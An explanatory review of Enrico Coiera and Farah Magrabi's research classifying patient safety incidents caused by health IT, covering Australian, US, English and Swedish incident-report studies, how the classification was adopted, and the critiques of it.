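# Enrico Coiera and Farah Magrabi's research on patient safety incidents caused by health IT

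## Learning from incident reports, and the first Australian study (to 2010)

Health IT is the software that clinicians and patients use to support care, and the equipment it runs on. It includes electronic health records, the order entry systems doctors use to request drugs and tests, and the archives that store X-rays and scans. These systems can make care safer, but they can also endanger patients. For example, a network failure can leave a clinic without its records, or a badly arranged menu can lead a doctor to select the wrong dose.

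Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera, health informatics researchers in Sydney, have studied patient safety incidents caused by health IT since the late 2000s. With colleagues, they collected reports of incidents in which health IT had harmed patients or put them at risk, and sorted the reports by what had gone wrong with the technology and how people used it. Magrabi, Mei-Sing Ong, William Runciman and Coiera published the group's founding study in 2010. It produced a classification of problem types, which the group later extended and safety agencies came to use.

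### Why medicine studies incident reports

An incident is an event or circumstance that unnecessarily harmed a patient, or could have. An incident report is a short account of an incident, sent by someone involved or by the equipment's maker to a hospital, a safety body or a regulator.

The World Health Organization, in *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), gives two reasons why health services came to rely on incident reports. Airlines and other high-risk industries had long investigated their accidents routinely, and had generally cut their risks more than health care had. It also seemed common sense to learn from what goes wrong. In medicine, a single report can also prompt a root-cause analysis, in which investigators reconstruct the sequence of events and keep asking why, and reports can give early warning of an unexpected drug reaction or an outbreak of infection.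 Magrabi's project extended these methods to software, according to Macquarie University's *Classifying patient safety incidents involving digital health*.

Experience has made WHO more sceptical of incident reporting. Reporting systems detect only 7–15% of adverse events, the incidents in which a patient is harmed. Staff hold back when they expect blame or doubt that anyone will act on their reports. Where they do report freely, there can be too many reports to handle. One large hospital in the English Midlands receives 30,000 a year. Few hospitals can investigate that many cases in depth, so the cause of an incident often remains a matter of local opinion. Analysts therefore group similar reports and look for a weakness that the cases share. This works only if the categories are good, and WHO lists poor classification among the obstacles to learning from incidents.

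Most incident reports have a similar structure. In *Classifying Health Information Technology patient safety related incidents*, Warm and Edwards (2012) tested the Sydney group's classification on reports from the national database for England and Wales. Each entry in that database has a date, a location, a specialty, a category such as medication error, the degree of harm and a free-text description. Anyone studying software depends heavily on the free text, but even with it, Warm and Edwards could not tell in most cases what type of system had been at fault.

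The terms for degrees of harm also needed agreed definitions. Earlier surveys had found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event". *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) gave one agreed definition for each of 48 terms. William Runciman, its lead author, also worked on the 2010 study. The paper defines a hazard as a circumstance, agent or action with the potential to cause harm. A report may describe only a hazard, as when a team takes a defibrillator to an emergency and finds that it does not work, but turns out not to need it.

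A near miss is an incident that did not reach the patient, usually because someone intervened. In their example, staff connect a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line but notice the mistake before the infusion starts. If the patient receives the blood and it happens to be compatible, the event is a no-harm incident. If the patient reacts to it and dies, it is a harmful incident, or adverse event. Harm means damage to the body or its functions and any resulting ill effects, including suffering, disability and death. An hour's delay is therefore not harm in itself, which matters for software because so many of its failures cause delays.

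### MAUDE and the duty to report

The 2010 study used an Australian database of voluntary reports. The Sydney group next turned to the United States, where reporting on medical devices is partly compulsory. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer must tell the agency within 30 days of learning that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to have such a result if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they do not know who made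 the device. They may report malfunctions but do not have to. Physicians' offices are not classed as reporting facilities. Clinicians, patients and consumers can report voluntarily, according to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*.

Because of these duties, the mix of problems in MAUDE reflects who had to report as well as what went wrong. When software crashes but hurts nobody, the report tends to come from the company that wrote it, if the company hears of the crash. If a nurse picks the wrong line from a crowded menu and corrects it a minute later, MAUDE may have no record of it.

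The FDA receives over two million device reports a year, according to its page *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. An entry typically gives the type of event (death, serious injury or malfunction) and a narrative of what happened. Entries from manufacturers often include the company's own evaluation. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns readers not to calculate rates or compare devices using these entries. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and often nobody has verified that the device caused the event. The database also doesn't record how often people use a device, so it lacks the denominator needed to calculate a rate. The same cautions apply to a voluntary hospital database.

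### The 2010 study

Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2010), in *An analysis of computer-related patient safety incidents*, searched 42,616 incidents in one Australian state's reporting database, covering 2003 to 2005, for those related to computers. They found 123, and 99 remained after they removed duplicates and unrelated reports. These 99 incidents described 117 separate problems, since one incident could involve several.

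Existing schemes were little help in sorting incidents caused by health IT. The international classification that Runciman and colleagues had worked on lists 13 types of incident, including medication, documentation, medical equipment and patient accidents, but none for software. A test result lost between two computer systems might be filed under "documentation", with nothing to mark it as an IT failure.

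So the group read a quarter of the incidents, between 25 and 31 depending on whether they drew the sample before or after cleaning the set, and looked for "natural categories", meaning kinds of problem that emerged from the reporters' own descriptions. Two coders then independently assigned each of the remaining incidents to one or more categories, and the group measured how closely the two agreed. The researchers also searched the free text for contributing factors and examined the medical specialty, time of day and consequences where a report gave them.

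The resulting scheme had 32 types of problem in four main groups. The numbers in the table were calculated from the published percentages. The descriptions draw on how Warm and Edwards applied a later version of the scheme, expanded with US data, to reports from Wales.

| Group | Share of 117 problems | Number | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information input | 31% | 36 | Wrong or missing entries; a system that will not accept an entry |
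| Information transfer | 20% | 23 | Slow networks; data that never arrive at their destination |
| Information output | 20% | 23 | Images or data from the wrong patient; gaps in what the screen shows |
| General technical | 24% | 28 | Systems out of action; users without access; faulty software configuration |

The first three groups cover the stages by which information moves through a computer, and the last covers failures of the system as a whole. The remaining seven problems probably belong under contributing factors, a further heading that Warm and Edwards list in the scheme. The 117 problems were spread over 32 types, an average of fewer than four per type, so the figures for the groups are more reliable than the figure for any single type.

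Magrabi and colleagues also divided the problems by origin. Machine problems, which are faults in hardware, software, networks or data, made up 55%. The other 45% were human-factors problems, which concern how people use a system and which the 2010 paper calls human-computer interaction problems. This division is separate from the grouping in the table. For example, a blood result that disappears between the laboratory's computer and the ward's is a machine problem with transfer, while typing the result into the wrong patient's record is a human-factors problem with input.

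Some of the boundaries between categories take judgement, and two teams that drew them differently would publish different percentages from the same reports. Warm and Edwards had to discuss how to classify network faults, because a network failure can keep a clinician from using a program or stop data the clinician has already entered from being sent. They classified the first as an access problem, under general technical, and the second as a transfer problem.

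Machine problems mainly delayed the start or completion of clinical tasks (70%), while human-factors problems mainly led to rework (78%). This is roughly what one would expect, since staff can wait for a system that is down or get the information another way, but after a wrong entry someone else has to find the mistake and redo the task.

The 2010 paper reports that 26 incidents (38%) had a noticeable consequence but no harm, and 23 (34%) had no noticeable consequence. These percentages imply a total of about 68 incidents, not 99. The researchers examined consequences only where a report mentioned them, so about 30 reports probably did not. That leaves about 19 incidents in other grades of severity. None of these was a death, according to Magrabi, Ong and Coiera's 2016 chapter, *Health IT for Patient Safety and Improving the Safety of Health IT*. (The chapter gives the Australian total as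 117 incidents, but 117 is the number of problems.) If the percentages for delay and rework are based on the same 68 or so incidents, each represents a few dozen cases at most. The set is too small to establish whether machine problems or human-factors problems are more dangerous to patients.

### One case through the scheme

In one example from the 2010 data, described in the 2016 chapter, an order entry system did not let clinicians change or cancel an order for a chemotherapy protocol (a set schedule of cancer drugs and doses) once they had entered it.

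If a doctor using this system selects the wrong protocol, the slip is a human-factors problem and belongs under information input. The missing cancel function is arguably a separate machine problem, since the system lacks it however careful the doctor is. A coder could reasonably record both, and double entries like this explain how 99 incidents contain 117 problems. The seriousness of the incident depends on what happens next. If a pharmacist notices the wrong order and withholds the drugs, it is a near miss. If the patient receives the drugs and is harmed, it is a harmful incident. If the doctor chose the right protocol and only discovered that the order could not be undone, the report describes a hazard.

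A hospital that labels the case as user error will probably think of training, although a cancel button would do more good. Magrabi and colleagues discuss it under system design, as software that makes it harder for people to recover from their own mistakes. In the 2010 paper, they had already concluded much the same from the data as a whole, writing that interfaces should make it safe to enter and retrieve clinical information and should help users detect and correct both errors and malfunctions. On that view, even a problem counted as human in the 55–45 split may call for a change to the software.

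### What 0.2% means

The 99 incidents make up 0.2% of the 42,616 in the database. Because this is a share of reports, it can't show that computers were a negligible source of danger in Australian hospitals. It doesn't account for how often staff used computers or how many patients those computers affected, and the total includes every other kind of mishap that people thought worth reporting.

The numerator is also doubtful, because a search can find a computer-related incident only if the reporter recognised the computer's part in it and wrote that down. A nurse who gives a wrong dose after misreading a screen may well report a medication error without mentioning the screen. Warm and Edwards suspected something similar in Wales, where all 149 of their IT incidents had caused low harm or none. They suggested that staff who report a death or a permanent injury would probably describe it in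 clinical terms, even if technology had contributed.

Their 149 incidents came from 149,532 reports, or 0.1%, and they had searched only under a category for IT and telecommunications failures. *Classification of medication incidents associated with information technology* (2013), a Dutch study, covered 4,161 medication incidents that hospitals and community pharmacies had reported over a year, and traced 668 of them, or 16.1%, to IT. In the pharmacies alone the figure was 21.5%. The Dutch study looked only at medication incidents, in later years, and it counted a pharmacist's confusion between two similar drug names on a poorly designed screen as an IT problem. Much of the gap may therefore come from what each database collected and how its analysts identified IT problems, rather than from more dangerous software in the Netherlands.

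The Australian number does show that at least 99 times in three years, in one state, someone found a computer problem serious enough to report as a matter of patient safety. The true number was almost certainly higher, because reporting systems miss most adverse events and this one wasn't designed to track software. Reports like these are good evidence that a given kind of failure happens, and Warm and Edwards recommend using them this way, to turn a theoretical risk into a known one. For a list of failure types, that evidence matters more than the percentage. A list drawn from 99 incidents was still bound to have gaps, and Magrabi and colleagues ended their paper by calling for more incident reports and other sources of information to fill them.

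## US, English and general practice reports (2011 to 2016)

The Sydney group first looked for the missing failure types in MAUDE. In *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology safety problems* (2012), Magrabi, Ong and colleagues ran a standardised search of 899,768 reports from January 2008 to July 2010 and found 1,100 about health IT. Removing duplicates and unrelated reports left 678, which described 436 events. Reports outnumber events because a hospital and a manufacturer may each report the same event.

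The researchers used much the same method as in the Australian study, but they also read the first batch of events for problems that their 32 categories did not cover. They measured agreement between the two coders with the kappa statistic, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. The 436 events contained 712 problems, or about 1.6 per event.

### What the US reports added

The group added four technical categories to its list: software functionality, system configuration, interface with devices, and network configuration. Functionality concerns what a program can do. One order entry system in the US data, for example, did not let doctors stop or change an order. Configuration concerns how someone has set up a program or network, which may otherwise work properly. A device interface connects a record system to a piece of equipment, such as a spirometer, which measures breathing.

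MAUDE was useful for finding such faults because a manufacturer can examine its own product and describe what failed inside it, while a nurse reporting the same event might only know that the screen froze. Of the 712 problems, 96% involved the machine and 4% involved human factors.

Hazards made up 46% of the events, and another 46 events (11%) involved patient harm. The reports linked four deaths to health IT, though such links in MAUDE are often unverified.

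Magrabi and colleagues presented an analysis of the adverse events at a conference in 2011. Their 2016 chapter describes several cases from the US data. In one, doctors using a prescribing system had to scroll through a drop-down menu with far too many options in a counter-intuitive order, and a patient received an excessive dose. In another, a health record displayed patients' weight in pounds when the clinicians worked in kilograms. Doctors calculate many doses per kilogram of body weight, so a clinician who read pounds as kilograms could give more than twice the intended dose.

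The menu case, like the chemotherapy order in the Australian data, could be classified as a human-factors problem, a machine problem or both, so the 96% figure depends partly on how the coders classified such cases.

The products in the sample also depend partly on which companies chose to take part. Magrabi and colleagues explain in the chapter that the FDA did not enforce its reporting requirements for health IT at the time, although some manufacturers voluntarily listed their systems and reported incidents. Software contracts often contained "hold harmless" clauses, which protected vendors from lawsuits and in effect discouraged customers from discussing software errors in public. Health IT accounted for only 0.1% of the MAUDE reports searched, but for these reasons that share is a poor measure of how safe the software was.

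### England's national programme

England's national programme for IT introduced large-scale computer systems into the National Health Service, and from 2005 a dedicated team handled safety problems that health care organisations and manufacturers reported. Magrabi, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical safety of England's national programme for IT*, analysed all 850 events that the team managed between September 2005 and November 2011. Co-authors Maureen Baker and Stuart Harrison had also written about England's safety programme elsewhere.

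Most of the events had not affected anyone yet:

| Outcome | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 574 | 68% |
| Observable effect on the delivery of care | 205 | 24% |
| Near miss | 36 | 4% |
| Harm to a patient | 22 | 3% |
| No noticeable consequence | 11 | 1% |
| Complaint | 2 | under 1% |

Three of the 22 harmful events were deaths. The researchers identified 1,606 contributing problems in the 850 events and classed 92% of them as technical, their term for machine problems.

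Some of the cases in the 2016 chapter come from this study. A network fault disabled one hospital's image archive for six hours. Staff could not read or create records, so they cancelled procedures and rescheduled clinics. In another case, images from a child's full-body X-ray were lost between the X-ray machine and the archive. Staff had to repeat the X-ray, exposing the child to radiation a second time. In a third case, a doctor could not see the result of an HIV test from a patient's earlier admission because the system was designed, for privacy, to show it only to the physician who had ordered it.

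The authors concluded that the problems were well-understood difficulties of introducing IT and were not unique to England. However, the national programme did make scale easier to study.

### Large-scale events

Magrabi and colleagues defined a large-scale event as one that affected ten or more people or more than one IT system. There were 191 of these, or 23% of the sample. Of these, 39% disrupted care and 6% were near misses, compared with 20% and 4% of smaller events. The difference in disrupted care is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in near misses is based on roughly a dozen large-scale events and two dozen smaller ones, and would not be convincing alone.

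A single health IT fault can endanger many patients, whereas a mistake on a paper chart usually endangers only the patient whose chart it is. Many clinicians use the same program, and a faulty program repeats its error wherever the same conditions arise. If a supplier distributes a drug database with a wrong dose in it, every doctor who looks up that drug sees the wrong dose. If a hospital's network fails, every department that depends on it is affected at once. *Using automated methods to detect safety problems with health information technology*, a later review of detection methods, identifies this capacity to harm many patients in a single event as a difference between health IT and most other risks to patients.

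Scale can also expose a fault that testing missed. Magrabi and colleagues describe a health record with a programming flaw that assigned test results to the wrong patients, but only when the system was processing large volumes of results. A trial with a few dozen results would not have revealed it.

Counts of events don't show how many patients each event affected. A network failure that closes ten clinics counts as one event, as does a single mistyped prescription. The 23% is therefore a share of reports, and large-scale events probably accounted for a much higher share of affected patients. The English authors recommended that large IT projects give these events priority.

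According to the same review, clinicians' reports, the main way of detecting health IT problems, often appear well after the event. A late report about a fault that affected one patient may still help another hospital, but a fault in shared software may affect more patients every day until someone works out what is happening.

### Australian general practice

A family doctor's clinic may lack the IT departments and safety teams that hospitals and national programmes have. Magrabi, Siaw-Teng Liaw, Michael Kidd and colleagues, including Runciman and Coiera, therefore asked 87 general practitioners across Australia to report IT incidents online or by telephone between May 2012 and November 2013, in a project called TechWatch. The doctors reported 90 incidents that had an observable effect on care, including near misses and harm.

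That is about one incident per doctor in 19 months, but it doesn't measure how often software fails in general practice. Doctors who agree to take part may be more alert to IT problems than their colleagues, and busy doctors may report only the incidents they remember.

The researchers compared the incidents with what could have happened in a paper system. Some errors were unique to IT and came from user interfaces, routine updates to software and drug databases, and the transfer of patients' records from one software package to another. An update or a transfer can affect many patients at once, so large-scale events are possible even in a small clinic.

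Other errors were possible on paper but more likely with a computer. Macquarie University's account of the study mentions doctors who selected the wrong drug from a drop-down menu or ordered medication for the wrong patient after a distraction. In one case described in the 2016 chapter, a phone call interrupted a physician, who then went back to the wrong record and wrote a prescription for the wrong patient. That mistake is harder to make with a paper file open on the desk. Doctors also relied on the structured notes the computer showed them and didn't check other records that were harder to reach.

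Other errors, such as confusing two patients' identities or keeping part of a record on paper and part on the computer, were in principle no different from errors with paper records. Medications and the running of the practice were affected most. Even when no patient was hurt, the problems interrupted work, wasted time and caused frustration.

According to Macquarie University, Kidd said at the time that Australian clinical software was not built to any common safety standard and that nobody systematically monitored it in use. The researchers recommended watching for problems when clinics move old records to a new system or update their current one. This advice is practical because clinics usually know both dates in advance.

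### Why the machine share varies

The early Australian study had put machine problems at 55%. The US and English figures are much higher:

| Source | Who reported | Problems | Machine | Human-factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian state database, 2003–2005 | Health care staff, voluntarily | 117 | 55% | 45% |
| MAUDE, 2008–2010 | Manufacturers, hospitals and individuals | 712 | 96% | 4% |
| English IT safety team, 2005–2011 | Health care organisations and manufacturers | 1,606 | 92% | 8% |

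The difference probably arises because each source collects different things, since American clinicians are very unlikely to have made a tenth as many mistakes with their software as Australian ones. Manufacturers must report malfunctions, which skews MAUDE towards machine problems, and a team set up to look after IT systems will likewise hear mostly about faults in those systems.

Hazards, which made up two thirds of the English events, add to the imbalance. Before any patient is affected, an engineer can report that a program sometimes fails to show an allergy warning, but a user's slip leaves much less to report unless it has consequences.

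An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a hospital has 100 machine problems and 100 human-factors problems in a year, so the true share of machine problems is 50%. If staff report 50 of the machine problems and 41 of the human-factors problems to a general incident database, machine problems make up 55% of the reports. If another channel receives the same 50 machine problems but only two human-factors problems, the share is 96%, although the hospital is equally safe.

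Direct observation supports this and suggests that problems of use are common. In an Australian study that Magrabi and colleagues cite, researchers searched for prescribing errors in hospital computer systems instead of relying on reports, and found 1,164. Selection errors accounted for 43% of these, failure to complete a prescribing task for 32% and editing errors for 21%.

The proportion of events that harmed a patient depends just as much on the source. It was 11% in MAUDE and 3% in the English programme. Part of that gap arises because the English figure includes hazards. Without them, it would be 22 out of 276, or 8%. *The effects and preventability of 2627 patient safety incidents* (2019), a separate study of general incident reports from England and Wales, found harm in about 18% of the incidents that reviewers could assess. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, which collects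 reports from the state's hospitals, found 3,099 reports related to electronic health records from 2004 to 2012. Only 16 (0.5%) involved harm, which was temporary in 15 cases and significant in one.

None of these percentages is a failure rate, any more than the Australian 0.2% was.

### "Four times as likely" to cause harm

In the English study's best-known result, Magrabi and colleagues found that human-factors problems were rarer than technical ones but "four times as likely" to result in patient harm. Harm resulted from 25% of human-factors problems and 8% of technical ones (odds ratio 3.98, 95% confidence interval 1.90 to 8.34).

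The figure of 3.98 is a ratio of odds, not percentages, so it is higher than the ratio of 25% to 8%, which is about three. The odds of something are the number of cases where it is true divided by the number where it is not. A share of 25% means odds of 25 to 75, or 0.33, and a share of 8% means odds of 8 to 92, or 0.087. Dividing the first by the second gives about 3.8, which differs from 3.98 because of rounding.

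The 25% figure also can't be the share of human-factors problems that led to harm, although the wording suggests it is. The study included about 131 human-factors problems and 1,475 technical ones. If 25% and 8% of them, respectively, had led to harm, the 22 harmful events would have involved about 150 problems, or seven per event, when the average event had fewer than two.

The percentages work if they are read the other way round, so that human-factors problems made up 25% of the problems in harmful events and 8% of the problems in all other events. The following counts, worked out from the published figures on that reading, give exactly the published odds ratio and confidence interval:

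| | In harmful events | In other events | Total | Share in harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-factors problems | 10 | 121 | 131 | 7.6% |
| Technical problems | 30 | 1,445 | 1,475 | 2.0% |

The odds ratio is (10 ÷ 30) ÷ (121 ÷ 1,445), or 3.98. It is the same whether one compares the rows or the columns, so the researchers could use it to compare the risk of harm even though 25% and 8% are not risks of harm. The ratio of the actual risks, shown in the last column, is about 3.75, so "four times as likely" slightly exaggerates the difference and "three times", the ratio of 25% to 8%, is too low. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks when the outcome is rare, as harm was here.

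The larger uncertainty comes from the small numbers, because the estimate depends on ten problems. Given the confidence interval, the data are compatible with odds of harm from about two to more than eight times as high for human-factors problems as for technical ones. If the coders had classed two of the ten as technical, the odds ratio would have been 3.0, and two coders could easily disagree about cases like the overlong drop-down menu.

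Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 40 problems in harmful events as independent, although they came from only 22 events. An event with several human-factors problems would count several times. If a technical fault and a user's slip both contributed to an injury, both count as problems that led to harm, even if one contributed much more than the other.

Reporting may matter more than any of this. If people tend not to report slips that hurt nobody, the reported slips will seem more dangerous than slips usually are. Suppose the English team heard of every harmless technical problem but only a quarter of the harmless human-factors problems. There would then have been 484 harmless human-factors problems instead of 121, and their risk of harm would be 10 in 494, or 2.0%, the same as for technical problems. Nobody knows what fraction was reported, but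 a quarter is plausible for mistakes that people correct within seconds.

There are still reasons to take the finding seriously. Staff notice when a system is down and can turn to paper or the telephone, but a plausible wrong dose may reach the patient before anyone questions it. In Pennsylvania, six of the 15 reports of temporary harm involved someone entering wrong medication data. The Sydney group later found a similar ratio for medical devices that use machine learning, though it took those reports from MAUDE, where harmless slips are also likely to be missing.

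## The finished classification, its adoption and its critics (2012 to 2026)

The Sydney group's classification began with 32 types of problem and gained four more from the US data. In 2019 the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a government agency, published a shorter version with 24 categories in four groups, titled *A health IT-related classification system*. Many rival schemes existed, and the Commission wanted one that hospitals could apply as they introduced electronic systems for managing medication.

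| Group | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Availability and infrastructure | 9 | A clinician cannot find a free workstation; a storm cuts off the power |
| Using the system | 5 | A doctor prescribes the wrong medication; a nurse misses the last page of a discharge summary |
| Problems with the system | 6 | A printed prescription does not match the screen; the software does not save entries |
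| Transitions and need for vigilance | 4 | Old prescriptions appear in the current chart after a change of system; staff lack a safe routine for when the system is down |

The categories in the 2010 version followed the path of information through the computer, from input to output. The newer groups are closer to how a hospital might divide the work of fixing problems, with equipment and networks in one group and software in another. The fourth group covers much of what the Australian general practitioners reported, including faulty updates and patient records split between paper and computer.

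### Who uses it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) made the classification the basis of a technical specification on reporting safety events that involve health software. ISO published the specification, *Health informatics* (ISO/TS 20405), in May 2018. Macquarie University correctly dates this to 2018, while the Commission dates it to 2019. ISO confirmed the specification in November 2025, so it remains current.

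The Commission's guidance for Australian hospitals followed in 2019. Macquarie University also reports that British Columbia has built the classification into its provincial incident monitoring system. This may matter more in practice than an ISO specification, which has no effect unless someone chooses to follow it.

The Commission also names the US Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, as a user, though using the classification can mean adopting only part of it. According to Wyatt, Benning and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a Taxonomy for Medication-Related Patient Safety Events*, researchers sorted 120 serious events reported to the Joint Commission, using a composite scheme that drew partly on the Sydney classification.

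The classification is popular among researchers. In a review for the Commission, *Literature review and environmental scan on approaches to the review and investigation* (2017), Makeham, Magrabi and colleagues found that 10 of 18 published investigations had used it. The review isn't an independent endorsement, because Magrabi co-wrote it, but anyone can check its count of published studies.

None of this produced a common standard. Three years after the ISO specification, Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents* that no international consensus existed on a standard format. They developed their own classification in Finland.

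### How complete the list is

Kim, Coiera and Magrabi reviewed 34 studies of health IT problems in 2017 and, according to Macquarie University, needed no new categories to code what they found. Two of the three reviewers had built the classification, and some of the studies had probably used it to sort their incidents. The reviewers also depended on what other researchers had published, and Wyatt and colleagues point out that only 21% of the studies gave quantitative data and many did not separate their categories clearly. The review shows that the classification covers the kinds of problem researchers had already described, but it would not have exposed a misfit if an earlier researcher had put an odd incident into the nearest category.

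Warm and Edwards applied an earlier version of the classification to reports of 149 Welsh incidents and could not place 19 of them (13%). Fifteen of the 19 were telephone breakdowns, included because the search covered telecommunications failures. Warm and Edwards accepted that such equipment falls outside what people normally mean by health IT. The other four involved computers that had crashed or broken, and they exposed a gap in the classification, because its technical categories then covered only software. Without the telephone breakdowns, the unplaced share is 4 out of 134, or 3%.

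The 2019 version has categories for workstations and printers that do not work, so all four would probably fit. Warm and Edwards also asked for a way to record that a machine, rather than a person, had retrieved the wrong record or left data out. The category for wrong output now covers both errors. Warm and Edwards judged the scheme suitable for their data and planned to keep using it.

*Classification of medication incidents associated with information technology* reports that Dutch researchers traced 668 medication incidents to IT and added terms to the classification where needed. An added term may cover a new kind of failure or only divide an existing category more finely. In the community pharmacies, 41% of the incidents involved choosing the wrong medicine, and a pharmacist who wants to prevent such mistakes needs more detail than "wrong entry". The additions are therefore stronger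 evidence that the classification was too coarse for pharmacy work than that it had missed a whole kind of failure.

In a more revealing test, Wyatt and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic had one reviewer try to sort medication incidents involving children under four schemes. The incidents came from 80 staff reports and 140 IT help desk tickets. The team used a version of the Sydney classification that included categories other researchers had proposed.

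| Scheme | Staff reports placed | Help-desk tickets placed |
|---|---|---|
| Health IT safety domains | 69 of 80 (86%) | 139 of 140 (99%) |
| Sociotechnical model | 69 of 80 (86%) | 140 of 140 (100%) |
| Sydney classification | 49 of 80 (61%) | 139 of 140 (99%) |
| Scheme the clinic chose to develop | 29 of 80 (36%) | 140 of 140 (100%) |

The same categories of the Sydney classification covered nearly all the help-desk tickets but well under two thirds of the staff reports. The main difference was that help-desk staff had noted the cause of each problem and how they solved it, while many staff reports did not contain enough information to choose a category. The 31 unclassified reports are therefore poor evidence that the classification is missing categories.

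A high placement rate can also be a bad sign if most tickets fall into one category. Under the safety domains, 92% of the tickets fell under one principle, complete and correct use of health IT, and knowing that would not help anyone decide what to repair.

The clinic rejected the Sydney classification because it had too many categories and focused on what had happened, while safety officers wanted to know why. But staff rarely know why software has failed, and the scheme the clinic preferred could classify fewer staff reports than any of the other three. Even with the help-desk notes, the clinic's two reviewers often disagreed about whether someone had set the system up incorrectly or had designed the process badly. This disagreement affected 14% of the tickets in the final test.

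### A wrong dose from a badly ordered list

A single incident can fit several categories in the Commission's version of the classification. Suppose a doctor selects 50 milligrams instead of 5 from a drop-down list whose doses are in no sensible order. The incident fits use error, in the group "using the system", where one example is a doctor prescribing the wrong medication. It also fits functionality, in the group "problems with the system", where one example is a drop-down list in a counterintuitive order. If a phone call had distracted the doctor, the incident would fit a third category, cognitive load.

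The classification allows a coder to record more than one problem for an incident. Jabin and Hammar (2022), in *Issues with the Swedish e-prescribing system*, found 47 problems in 24 incidents. In one incident, 30 prescriptions failed to pass from one system to another. Staff noticed the warning message in 13 cases and misinterpreted it in the other 17. For this incident, Jabin and Hammar recorded a problem of use, a missing output and a faulty interface between the systems.

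Other researchers, including Warm and Edwards, have allowed only one category per incident, which can change the results considerably. In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents, 50 are plainly machine problems, 30 are plainly slips and 20 resemble the drop-down case. Human-factors problems make up 50% of the total if coders treat the 20 as use errors, and 30% if they treat them as faults of functionality. If coders record both categories for those 20, there are 120 problems in total, of which 50 (42%) are human-factors problems.

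The names of the groups also don't reliably show whether people or machines caused the incidents. In ten of the 15 Welsh incidents under "human-computer interaction", the system was running but did not let someone record or open a patient's details. Counting those ten as machine problems reduces the human-factors share from 10% to 3%. In the 2019 version, "using the system" includes both a hacker's theft of records and privacy settings like the one that hid the HIV test result in England. The doctor in that case had not misused anything, so not every incident in this group is a user's mistake.

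### Before and after an investigation

In Sweden, a manufacturer must investigate when a health professional reports an incident involving its health IT. Jabin, Steen and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden*, used this rule to see how much a classification depends on who describes the incident. They took 37 incidents from a national collection covering June 2019 to June 2021 and classified each twice, first from the reporter's description and then from the manufacturer's account.

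Technical factors fell from 28 to 24 and human factors rose from 8 to 10. These totals suggest that little had changed, but the study's list of individual incidents gives a different picture:

| Label before investigation | Incidents | Technical after | Human after | Both after | No label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 28 | 17 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Human | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

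The label changed for 15 of the 32 incidents that had one at both stages. None of the eight first labelled as human problems kept only that label. In one of these, a patient's record contained another patient's information. At first it appeared that someone had sent the wrong details, but the investigation found a fault in how the software threaded messages.

The two coders agreed closely at both stages, with a kappa of about 0.85, so the labels changed mainly because the accounts had changed. But a report can lead both coders to the same wrong label. This is a problem for the 55–45 split in the 2010 Australian study, which was based on staff reports.

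Manufacturers have a reason to blame users, so their accounts may not be neutral. Under their accounts, eight incidents moved from technical to human and seven moved wholly or partly the other way. That doesn't suggest a strong bias, but 37 incidents are too few to rule one out.

Jabin and colleagues added the human and technical labels to the Sydney classification. They assigned these separately from the problem types, which came from an older version of the classification, and the two could disagree. One incident changed from technical to human while its problem types stayed the same. By the classification's own types, problems of use hardly changed, from 5 of 41 to 6 of 37, but "no output" fell from 11 to 1 and "system configuration" rose from 4 to 11. This is because clinicians see that something is missing and engineers then find the setting responsible. In one case, staff thought information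 had disappeared from a patient's record, when the system was withholding it by default to comply with data protection law.

The relabelling also affects the finding that human-factors problems are more often harmful, because the direction of the difference depended on which account the coders read. On the reporters' accounts, 2 of the 8 human incidents had harmed a patient, against 9 of the 28 technical ones. On the manufacturers' accounts, 5 of the 10 human incidents had done so, against 8 of the 24 technical ones. Jabin and colleagues note that the second result agrees with Magrabi's, but also that their sample is very small.

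### Jabin's critique

In 2024, Md Shafiqur Rahman Jabin, who led these Swedish studies, was still asking for a better classification in *The need for a refined classification system and national incident reporting system*. By August 2026 he had concluded that refinement could not solve the main difficulties. In *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, he argues that they come from classification itself, because any scheme has to turn a complicated process into separate items that people can count and compare.

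His example is a doctor who enters a medication order in a system that accepts the same order twice because of its design and the way the ward works. Someone notices the duplicate before it does harm. A coder classifying the incident might call it a medication error, a data entry error, a workflow problem or a software fault. Each label covers only one part of an event that happened because of all the parts together, and recording several labels makes those parts look like independent causes.

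The incident record also describes the moment when someone noticed the duplicate and leaves out the months in which staff adapted to an awkward screen. If the same thing happens on five wards, the database may contain five incidents with nothing linking them to one design. If "use error" is always available as a category, people come to accept it as an explanation, and the hospital retrains its doctors without changing the screen. Jabin expects software that sorts reports automatically to reproduce these limits on a larger scale.

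Much of this agrees with the Sydney group's writing, which treats safety as a property of the whole system of people and technology, as in the case of the chemotherapy order. Jabin cites a 2004 paper that Coiera wrote with Ash and Berg, among other works, when he warns that hospitals will answer design problems with training. He also fairly cites the group's 2010 and English studies as examples of the division between technical and human error, since both reported their results that way.

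The classification partly addresses his criticism. It counts the badly ordered list as a problem with the system, and it has a category for software that doesn't fit the way people work together. In the English study, Magrabi and colleagues analysed large-scale events separately, so they had not overlooked scale.

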